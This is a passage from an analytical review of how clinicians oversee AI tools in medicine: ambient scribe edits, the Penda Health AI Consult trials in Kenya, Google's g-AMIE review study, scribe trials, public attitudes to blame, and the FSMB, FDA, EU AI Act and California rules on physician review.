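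In a companion study, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Irvine clinicians why they edit the drafts. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors to keep the record accurate, 25 mentioned adding detail that their specialty needs, 25 mentioned meeting billing, insurance or legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. The counts are rough because the interviewers showed everyone examples of common edits, which may have prompted some of the answers. Still, they are good evidence that a hospital can't treat the number of edits as a count of the scribe's errors.

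Some of the errors they described would be dangerous. One scribe recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Another picked up a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy when a nurse came into the room. A doctor who was there can recognise both mistakes if they read the sentence.

Other edits concerned how certain the note should sound. Clinicians complained that the scribe turned a possible diagnosis into a firm one, or treated a disease as confirmed when they had only ordered tests for it. They restored the uncertainty partly for accuracy and partly to protect themselves. One clinician preferred to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the patient later turned out to have it. These edits made up only 4.1% of the edited passages, but they deserve more attention than that share suggests because a possible diagnosis recorded as certain may reappear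 in every later summary of the chart.

Billing edits can have little to do with the quality of the draft, because a scribe's note that records the conversation perfectly may still lack details needed for billing. A neurosurgeon needed the note to say how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because an insurer would not otherwise approve the operation. An oncologist had to document consent in far more detail than anyone would naturally use with a patient.

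### Whether editing declines with use

Clinicians who grow complacent would probably edit less as they get used to a scribe, but none of these studies establishes whether editing declines. Guo and colleagues did not measure how the edits at Irvine changed over time, and the Davis pilot lasted only two months. Use of drafted replies at NYU rose modestly, but the hospital was improving the drafts at the same time, so the rise is not evidence of complacency.

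A fall in editing would be hard to interpret from the log alone. Suppose that 20 of a clinician's first 100 drafts contain an important error and the clinician corrects 12 of them. A year later, the clinician corrects six in every 100 drafts. If a software update has halved the number of errors to ten, the detection rate is still 60%. If there are still 20 errors, the detection rate has fallen to 30%. To know which had happened, a hospital would have to check a sample of drafts from each period against recordings.

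Clinicians also learn to speak in ways that produce better drafts. Several at Irvine told Guo and colleagues that they now say aloud what they would once have only looked at or pointed to, such as a rash on the right arm. Others summarise the visit at the end so that the scribe can record it. These habits should reduce errors and edits, but they may also make the consultation stranger for the patient, especially if the doctor starts using medical terms to get them into the note.

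Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said they used the scribe's notes to recall visits in more detail than they would have recorded themselves. This helps when the note is right. But a doctor who remembers the visit by reading the draft no longer has an independent memory to check it against, and may accept a plausible addition as something they had forgotten. The risk is probably greatest for clinicians who leave a day's notes until the evening.

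Clinicians may also carry old review habits over to AI drafts. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists report that they were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with a scribe. They knew the kinds of mistakes junior doctors make, but a scribe can put a strange one in an otherwise fluent note. They concluded that the clinician has to read every line. Their scribe can also take information from the chart, for example by matching a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's prescription for furosemide. This should make the draft more accurate, but clinicians can no longer check it from their memory of the conversation alone.

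### Skill after a period of assistance

The best-known medical evidence for Bainbridge's concern about lost skills comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspected growths on the live video. A 2025 Polish study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how experienced endoscopists performed without the software after a period of having access to it.

Four centres had introduced the AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

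The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists' exposure to the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. Critics pointed out that the centres carried out many more colonoscopies after the software arrived, and tired endoscopists may find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The endoscopists may instead have become used to the prompts and searched less carefully without them, in which case a little practice might restore their performance.

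The study is only indirectly relevant to language models. Finding a growth on a moving image takes visual attention, and the software helps during the search. A scribe takes over the writing after a consultation that the doctor still conducts, so the doctor might lose practice in writing notes without getting worse at examining patients. The risk to clinical judgement would be greater if doctors rely on writing the note to notice that the findings don't fit together, or if the model also suggests the diagnosis. Researchers could run a comparable test of scribes by having clinicians write some notes unaided before they start using one and again a year later, and checking both sets against recordings of the visits.

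## Trials of whole workflows in simulated and live clinics

Edit logs and interface experiments each cover one part of a clinician's work. Some researchers have instead tested whole workflows, and a few have followed the patients afterwards. In one workflow, a model checks the clinician's entries and raises alerts. In another, a model interviews the patient and a physician approves its plan, and a third uses an ambient scribe.

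### A model that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. With Penda's tool, AI Consult, the clinician writes and OpenAI's GPT-4o looks for errors, which reverses the roles in draft review. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who didn't.

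An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The version in the study runs by itself. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, the system sends everything entered so far to the model. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and a colour:

- Green means no concern. A tick appears and the clinician carries on.
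- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the decision as it was.

Much of the design work went into avoiding alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many that don't matter. Early prompts produced red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold, though missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert set off a check of the half-finished section the clinician was typing, which often produced another red alert. Penda had also considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract.

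From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. The software ran silently for the second group, recording the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on five-point scales, without knowing which group each came from. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

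The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
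| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The panel could judge only what clinicians had written down, so it could not distinguish a clinician who asked about a symptom without recording the answer from one who never asked. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so part of the improvement in history-taking may be better record-keeping. This explains less of the fall in treatment errors, because the length of a note doesn't change whether a prescription is wrong. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only slightly to moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error, but random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

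OpenAI had an interest in the result because it sells the model. It also funded the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random allocation and blinded rating limit how much these ties could have distorted the comparison. The analysis code is public, but the raw data are not.

### How clinicians responded to the alerts

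Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first weeks, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved the problems little more often than clinicians who couldn't. Penda found that the software often responded too late, and rewrote it to answer in under three seconds on average. From March it also appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and told them their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked among colleagues.

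The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The drop in treatment errors was 13% in this period, compared with 4% (95% confidence interval −3 to 11) in the first month. Korom and colleagues conclude that active rollout was essential. It probably helped, but the software had also improved and clinicians were more practised by then, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coaching.

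The share of visits in which the first check gave a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may also have learned to word their notes to avoid red alerts, especially once their managers were ranking them on it. But the blinded physicians also found fewer errors, so this can't be the whole explanation.

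Even after this encouragement, one visit in five ended with an unresolved critical warning. Sometimes the clinician had good reason to leave the warning unresolved. One complained of still getting red alerts for prescribing injections after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. Others mentioned alert fatigue, or said that the model kept changing its recommended approach. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first but got worse again towards the end.

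When the model's final rating for treatment was a green tick, physicians still found an error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. For tests, the rates were similar (31% for green, 29% for red). A clinician who took green as approval would therefore miss many errors, although some of the errors recorded reflect disagreement among the physicians.

The median visit also lasted longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), which adds more than an hour for a clinician who sees 20 patients.

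Patients did about equally well in both groups. At a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this call. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those given inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (8% against 12%).

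Staff filed 12 safety reports, and Penda's review found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned patients who died, one in each group. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool, though the software silently recorded several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The model recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not always appear on the screen that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

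### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

A mostly different group of researchers then ran a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and analysed 9,347 of the patients those officers saw between April and July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

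The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

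The direction of the result therefore depends on the adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while another supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the others. But the apparent benefit emerges only after adjustment, and its interval is compatible with no effect, so it is weak evidence that the tool helped patients.

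The trial was also too small to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 45,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that drop, nearly ten times as many as this one had.

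Two features of the trial may have reduced any real effect. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study's larger improvements came with coaching and rankings. The trial also began four days after that study ended, in the same clinics. If clinicians were randomised without regard to their earlier group, about half of the control clinicians who had worked there throughout the earlier study had just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult and would have kept whatever they had learned from it.

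Some benefits would not appear within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart, which she says she would have missed without the tool's double check. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Without the tool, the child might have gone home and still been counted as a success two weeks later.

When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its headline on these ratings. But more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure, showed no clear improvement. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower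 per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had followed at least some of the advice in at least 484 of those, since they ignored it entirely in only 232 of the 1,000 cases. Most of the advice was sound, so the usual fault was probably following too little of it. This is the opposite of automation bias, and training staff only to distrust the model could make it worse.

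Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the three extra minutes in the earlier study did not recur. Clinicians may have become quicker with practice, or they may have spent less time on the alerts when nobody was ranking them.

### Approving a plan after the consultation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Google of g-AMIE, a system that uses Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model holds the consultation and the physician comes in afterwards, whereas in Kenya the clinician met the patient before the model gave its view. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. It must not tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second component checks every message for such advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the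 message up to three times. A third writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient.

The researchers designed the reviewing screen with ten physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note has four sections, which cover the patient's account, the measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. The physician can edit every part of the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

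The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scripted cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who or what had held the consultation, and a separate panel of physicians rated both the original and edited versions.

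| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First diagnosis correct (automated scoring) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Cases in which edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |

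These figures are not a fair comparison of g-AMIE with ordinary clinicians. Physicians learn to think about diagnosis while they take a history and to discuss it with the patient, and those in the study were asked to suppress this habit without training. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably underestimate what clinicians can do.

The reviewing physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. The edits had less effect on its management plans, and overall they did not significantly improve either the diagnoses or the plans. Edits to diagnoses drafted by humans helped more often. The earlier calculation for draft review predicts that edits will help less often when drafts are more accurate.

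The panel's ratings may be partly to blame. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and the panel may have marked the shorter versions down. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that existing standards for judging notes don't work well for this kind of document. They also found that reviewers consistently corrected statements wrongly attributed to the patient. This is plausible because reviewers could check facts against the on-screen transcript but had no comparable source for checking a judgement.

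A high approval rate is also poor evidence that reviewers checked the work well. Reviewers approved g-AMIE's message in 93% of cases, but the panel rated their decision favourably in only half. It usually objected because it thought they had not edited the notes properly. The screen's limited options may be part of the problem. Reviewers said in interviews that they wanted other ways to contact the patient or escalate care. A physician with one small question could either send the message anyway or call for another consultation, which makes approval the easier choice.

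Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in a previous study. At that rate, the arrangement saves physician time if fewer than 40% of patients then need a full consultation. But the two times come from different studies, and typing to a patient is slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be much smaller. Reviewers also found the work mentally demanding, and g-AMIE's longer notes took slightly more time to review than those by human clinicians.

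Google has since tested AMIE with real patients under a different kind of oversight, in which a person monitored the conversations live for safety, according to ReachMD. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients with urgent concerns used AMIE before a primary care visit. Google Research says the study took place at one centre, in partnership with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its first three in 75%. Its management plans were about as safe as the physicians' but less practical and less cost-effective.

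In this study, patients could see possible diagnoses before a physician had approved them, which g-AMIE's design does not allow. At the appointment that followed, the physician could examine the patient and ask any questions the model had missed. The results are encouraging evidence that the model can take a history from real patients, but they don't show whether a physician who only reads the transcript would catch its mistakes.

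### Randomised trials of scribes

Trials of ambient scribes have mostly tested whether the tools make clinicians' work easier. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, identifies two randomised trials as the best evidence. In one of them, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its competitor Nabla, or work as usual. Task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale that usually runs to 400. Work exhaustion also fell significantly.

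These changes are smaller than some uncontrolled studies suggest. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no comparison group, and clinicians who try a new tool at a bad time may feel better a month later anyway. Randomisation accounts for this, but physicians still know whether they have a scribe, and those who were hoping for one and got it may report more relief. When the review pooled studies of burnout, the range of effects expected in a new setting included no benefit.

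The evidence on time is weaker. The review's pooled estimate is a reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. Even when scribes reduce writing time, they may not shorten the day. In the simulated primary care visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians spent 36.3% of the visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, yet visits were not significantly shorter. Clinicians had to spend some time reviewing the notes, and they may have spent some of the time saved talking to the patient.

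None of these measures could detect an error that a physician had missed. A physician who signed a note without reading it would save time and feel less burdened, so careless review could improve a scribe's results on these measures.

A trial could detect missed errors by recording consultations in both groups and comparing the signed notes with the recordings. This would also count the mistakes in notes that physicians type themselves. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of rated drafts had a serious error. If physicians missed half of these, about 2.7% of signed notes would have one. To distinguish that from a rate of 1.5% in typed notes, researchers would need to check about 2,400 visits in each group, and more to allow for differences between physicians. A trial of a few hundred physicians produces far more visits, so the main obstacles are getting consent to record and the work of checking the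 notes.

### Independent judgement and the cost of false alarms

The three arrangements require the clinician to think at different points, and they give different reasons to look more closely.

| | Clinician's own judgement | What prompts a closer look | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Before each alert | A yellow or red signal | The clinician's time, and sometimes an unnecessary test |
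| g-AMIE | While reading the transcript and the model's plan | Every case needs approval | The reviewer's time, and delay for the patient |
| Ambient scribe | During the visit | Nothing specific in the draft | A few moments of rereading |

With AI Consult, clinicians make an independent judgement without extra work, because they have to record their findings and diagnosis anyway. In the experiments on order of work, judging first was an added step. Clinicians' judgement in AI Consult is independent only until the first alert, because advice about the history may influence the diagnosis. A g-AMIE reviewer sees the model's assessment beside the transcript from the start. Hiding the assessment until the reviewer had entered a diagnosis would be a small change to the screen, but it would take some of the time the arrangement is meant to save.

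Estimates of how often AI Consult raises a false alarm depend on who is judging. The Kenyan experts had doubts about only 8% of red alerts, but they could see the model's advice while judging it and may have anchored on it. The blinded physicians in the earlier study, who never saw the alerts, found no significant diagnostic error in 54% of visits whose diagnosis was left in red. The two figures also measure different things, since advice to consider another diagnosis can be sensible even when the recorded one is acceptable.

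If a third of visits trigger a red alert, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day gets about seven interruptions. By the experts' figure, a doubtful alert would come up roughly every other day, which most people would tolerate. If half were unnecessary, clinicians would see three or four unnecessary alerts a day and would have good reason to start dismissing alerts without reading them. Each delay also makes other patients in the queue wait longer. Patients may also pay directly for a test the alert prompted, since more than two in five visits in the first Penda study were paid for in cash.

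Scribes avoid alert fatigue because they have no alerts, but clinicians must then decide how carefully to read every line. Skipping the check saves the clinician time, but the patient and whoever reads the note next bear the consequences of an error. With AI Consult, ignoring a red alert at least leaves a record, so Penda could count these cases and act on them.

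## What patients, clinicians and regulators expect of the reviewer

The clinician who signs a note or sends a reply is usually responsible for it, even if a model wrote the draft. Patients, medical boards and lawmakers mostly accept this, but they differ on how much the clinician must do. The main rules don't require a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Whom the public blames

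People judge a hospital more harshly after a medical injury if AI was involved. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments that Choi, Kim and colleagues published in 2026. The first, with 299 participants, found that people assigned more responsibility and were more inclined to take legal action when AI was involved than when the same event involved only a human doctor.

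The second experiment, with 602 participants, varied the physician's role. In one version, the AI did the main work and the physician had only limited oversight. In another, the AI produced an output and the physician reviewed it or built on it. In a third, the physician made an independent assessment and incorporated the AI's input. Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible in this last version and were less likely to say they would complain.

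The patient was harmed in every version, so the independent assessment did not prevent the injury. Participants were responding to how involved the physician was, which is a reasonable basis for blame but provides little evidence about safety. The researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital could follow that advice by changing what it tells patients without changing how its doctors work. Draft review, the usual arrangement for scribes and message tools, is closer to the second version than to the third.

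Patients' expectations can affect the information a reviewer gets. In a separate experiment that Cambridge Judge Business School describes, people reported symptoms for a fictional case, and those who believed they were writing to an AI gave reports of moderately lower quality than those who believed their reader was a doctor. This matters most where a model takes the history and a physician later reads the transcript, because the physician can't see what the patient left out.

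Surveys suggest many patients want a human check and doubt that their hospital will provide a good one. The University of Michigan's *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* reports that, in a 2023 US survey, 65.8% of adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interviews and similar research, believed the doctor always has a duty to check, because "The AI is not responsible; that’s just a tool."

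Opinion about who is responsible shifts when no clinician is involved. *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* reports that 110 of 146 parents and carers (75%) agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results when AI reads children's scans without human supervision. In an earlier survey of young people by the same researchers, 66% agreed. Adding a reviewer may therefore move some of the blame from the hospital to an individual doctor, whether or not the review makes the result more accurate.

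### What clinicians expect of themselves

Many clinicians accept responsibility for patient harm when AI was used. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked junior hospital doctors who should be responsible in such cases. Thirty-eight per cent named the clinician alone, and 48% named the clinician along with the hospital, the developer or both. The other 14% named the hospital and the developer together, and nobody named the developer alone. The percentages fit 29 respondents, so the 38% is only 11 doctors, and the true share among their colleagues could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half.

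Clinicians who accept responsibility for using a model may still not know what to do with a doubtful output. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they identify a practical problem, which is that a doctor can know a model's average accuracy and still not know whom to call when a recommendation looks wrong.

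*Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* reports the views of health workers and members of the public in Wales. Health workers wanted to know how far they would be liable for an AI's mistakes, and some respondents feared that clinicians would start blaming AI for their own. Patients and clinicians both wanted clinicians to be free to reject the AI's recommendations, but some respondents worried that clinicians would reject good ones without a reason. A rule that only encourages clinicians to override the AI would support that freedom but add to the worry about unjustified rejections.

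Lack of time limits clinicians' oversight more than lack of willingness does. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises an argument by Price, who doubts that individual clinicians can oversee medical AI well. Many know little about AI or systematic bias, though Price expects medical schools to narrow this gap. Price also expects that automation bias will persist under pressure and that heavy workloads will leave clinicians little time for oversight, especially in poorly funded settings.

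The physician Sam Ashoo breaks the work down further. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, lists three things to verify in a model's answer to a medical question:

1. The cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them.
2. The model has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and the patients they excluded.
3. The conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits this patient.

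A doctor can do the first by following a link. The second takes knowledge of the research, and the third may mean rebuilding the whole argument, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. This is a strong objection to asking a model questions in a field the doctor doesn't know. It applies less to a visit note, where the doctor's main task is to compare the text with a conversation they took part in.

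### Whether the rules require a review that works

A rule that requires a review to take place is much easier to write and enforce than one that requires the review to catch errors, because a hospital can record a signature but has to search for missed errors.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the 70 boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. In April 2024, its delegates adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. According to Ashoo, it makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Law360 quotes another provision, that physicians violate their professional duties if they fail to apply human judgment to any AI output. The policy also recognises that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system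 reached its recommendation, but they must still interpret it and justify what they decide.

This policy covers both the act of reviewing and its result. A doctor who reads a draft attentively but misses an error has applied judgment and is still accountable for the harm. FSMB (2024) describes the policy as recommending best practices to state boards, so it isn't itself a law. Boards discipline doctors, but the hospital controls much of what determines whether a doctor can meet this duty. Boards have no say, for example, in how many patients a hospital books into an afternoon clinic.

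The World Medical Association (WMA) similarly wants a "physician in the loop" who keeps ultimate clinical responsibility. In Australia, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, the national regulator of health practitioners requires human judgement of AI outputs, and government guidance makes the clinician responsible for confirming that records are accurate and complete. Completeness is hard to confirm, since clinicians found only half of the important omissions even when researchers had told them to look for omissions.

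The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a test to the software instead of the doctor. Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, about a patient or in general.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about a patient's care.
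- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they aren't meant to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on applying these conditions. The fourth condition requires only that a review be possible, so software can meet it even if the doctor never opens a source. The FDA does not itself review software that meets all four conditions, so the doctor's opportunity to check replaces the regulator's check.

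The Epic Sepsis Model, an older kind of predictive software, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external study. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the FDA had not cleared it because hospitals used it as decision support, and only the hospitals oversaw it. FDA clearance might not have caught the problem. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, cites an analysis that found most cleared AI devices had relied on retrospective studies at a single site.

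Language models make the fourth condition harder to apply because they can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. In a 2026 study that Ashoo cites, evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models wrote in medical assessments. A developer can convince a reader that the basis for the output is on the screen, but a busy physician would still have to find the third or more of the text that lacks support.

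Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring effective review. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

Article 26 also places duties on hospitals and other organisations that use such systems. According to a summary by Cognizant, a consultancy, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. This makes the institution, which controls staffing, partly responsible for oversight. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must detect errors, and awareness of automation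 bias may not be enough to prevent it. The physicians in the planted-error trial in Pakistan had trained in using language models and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall into neither group.

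Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a human. Clinics can leave out this notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to review messages, and it requires the provider to read the text, not just click through it. But it still applies if the provider misses an error. Many physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues sent erroneous drafts unchanged. If they had read those drafts in a California clinic, the patients would have received a false statement without the notice that might have made them question it. The notice may not protect patients much either, since someone who receives it with every message will probably stop reading it.

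| Rule | Who has to act | Must a review happen? | Must it catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB policy | Physician | Yes, for any AI output | The physician is accountable for harm if it doesn't |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Developer | No, but it must be possible | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developer and hospital | The hospital must assign competent overseers | The design must allow effective oversight, with no set detection rate |
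| California AB 3030 | Clinic | Only if it wants to omit the notice | No |

A rule could require evidence that the review works. For example, a hospital could insert 50 known errors into drafts over a year, with software to stop any that clinicians miss, and report how many they caught. If they caught 40, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish a good check from a poor one, though the detection rate would depend on how subtle the planted errors were.

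### What hospitals do after launch

Each person who reviews individual drafts sees only a small share of a tool's output and can't easily notice that the tool is getting worse, so somebody has to collect the reviewers' findings. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The researchers responded with a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

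This result doesn't fully support Yesil's headline. A study may have left out a committee that existed, and doctors may have kept checking individual outputs without a formal system for overseeing the tool. Yesil's summary gives neither the review's title nor its authors, so a reader can't tell how they chose the 12 studies or how many involved language models. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments, finding no such system in any of them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all deployments having one.

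According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they deploy, and monitoring is seldom funded and even more rarely required by law. Performance can deteriorate when laboratory equipment, coding habits or the patient mix changes. The vendor of a language model may also replace it. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University told TechTarget that a single evaluation isn't enough and that hospitals need flexible, continuing monitoring.

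*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how one health system governs an AI agent inside its electronic health record. The governance combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking in one continuous system. The paper calls such working examples rare. One scribe project it cites measured documentation time and burnout across 8,527 consultations by 20 clinicians, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

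Live feedback from clinicians would reveal a rise in strange drug names much sooner than a rise in omissions that leave the text plausible, so a hospital would still need to check some outputs against recordings or charts.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations that people had with an AI coach between therapy sessions. It says that having clinicians review every message is impractical and likely to cause errors through fatigue, and that occasional unplanned review would miss important failures. It advises therapists to ask how often humans review conversations, how the service chooses which conversations to review, and what happens when a reviewer finds a problem.

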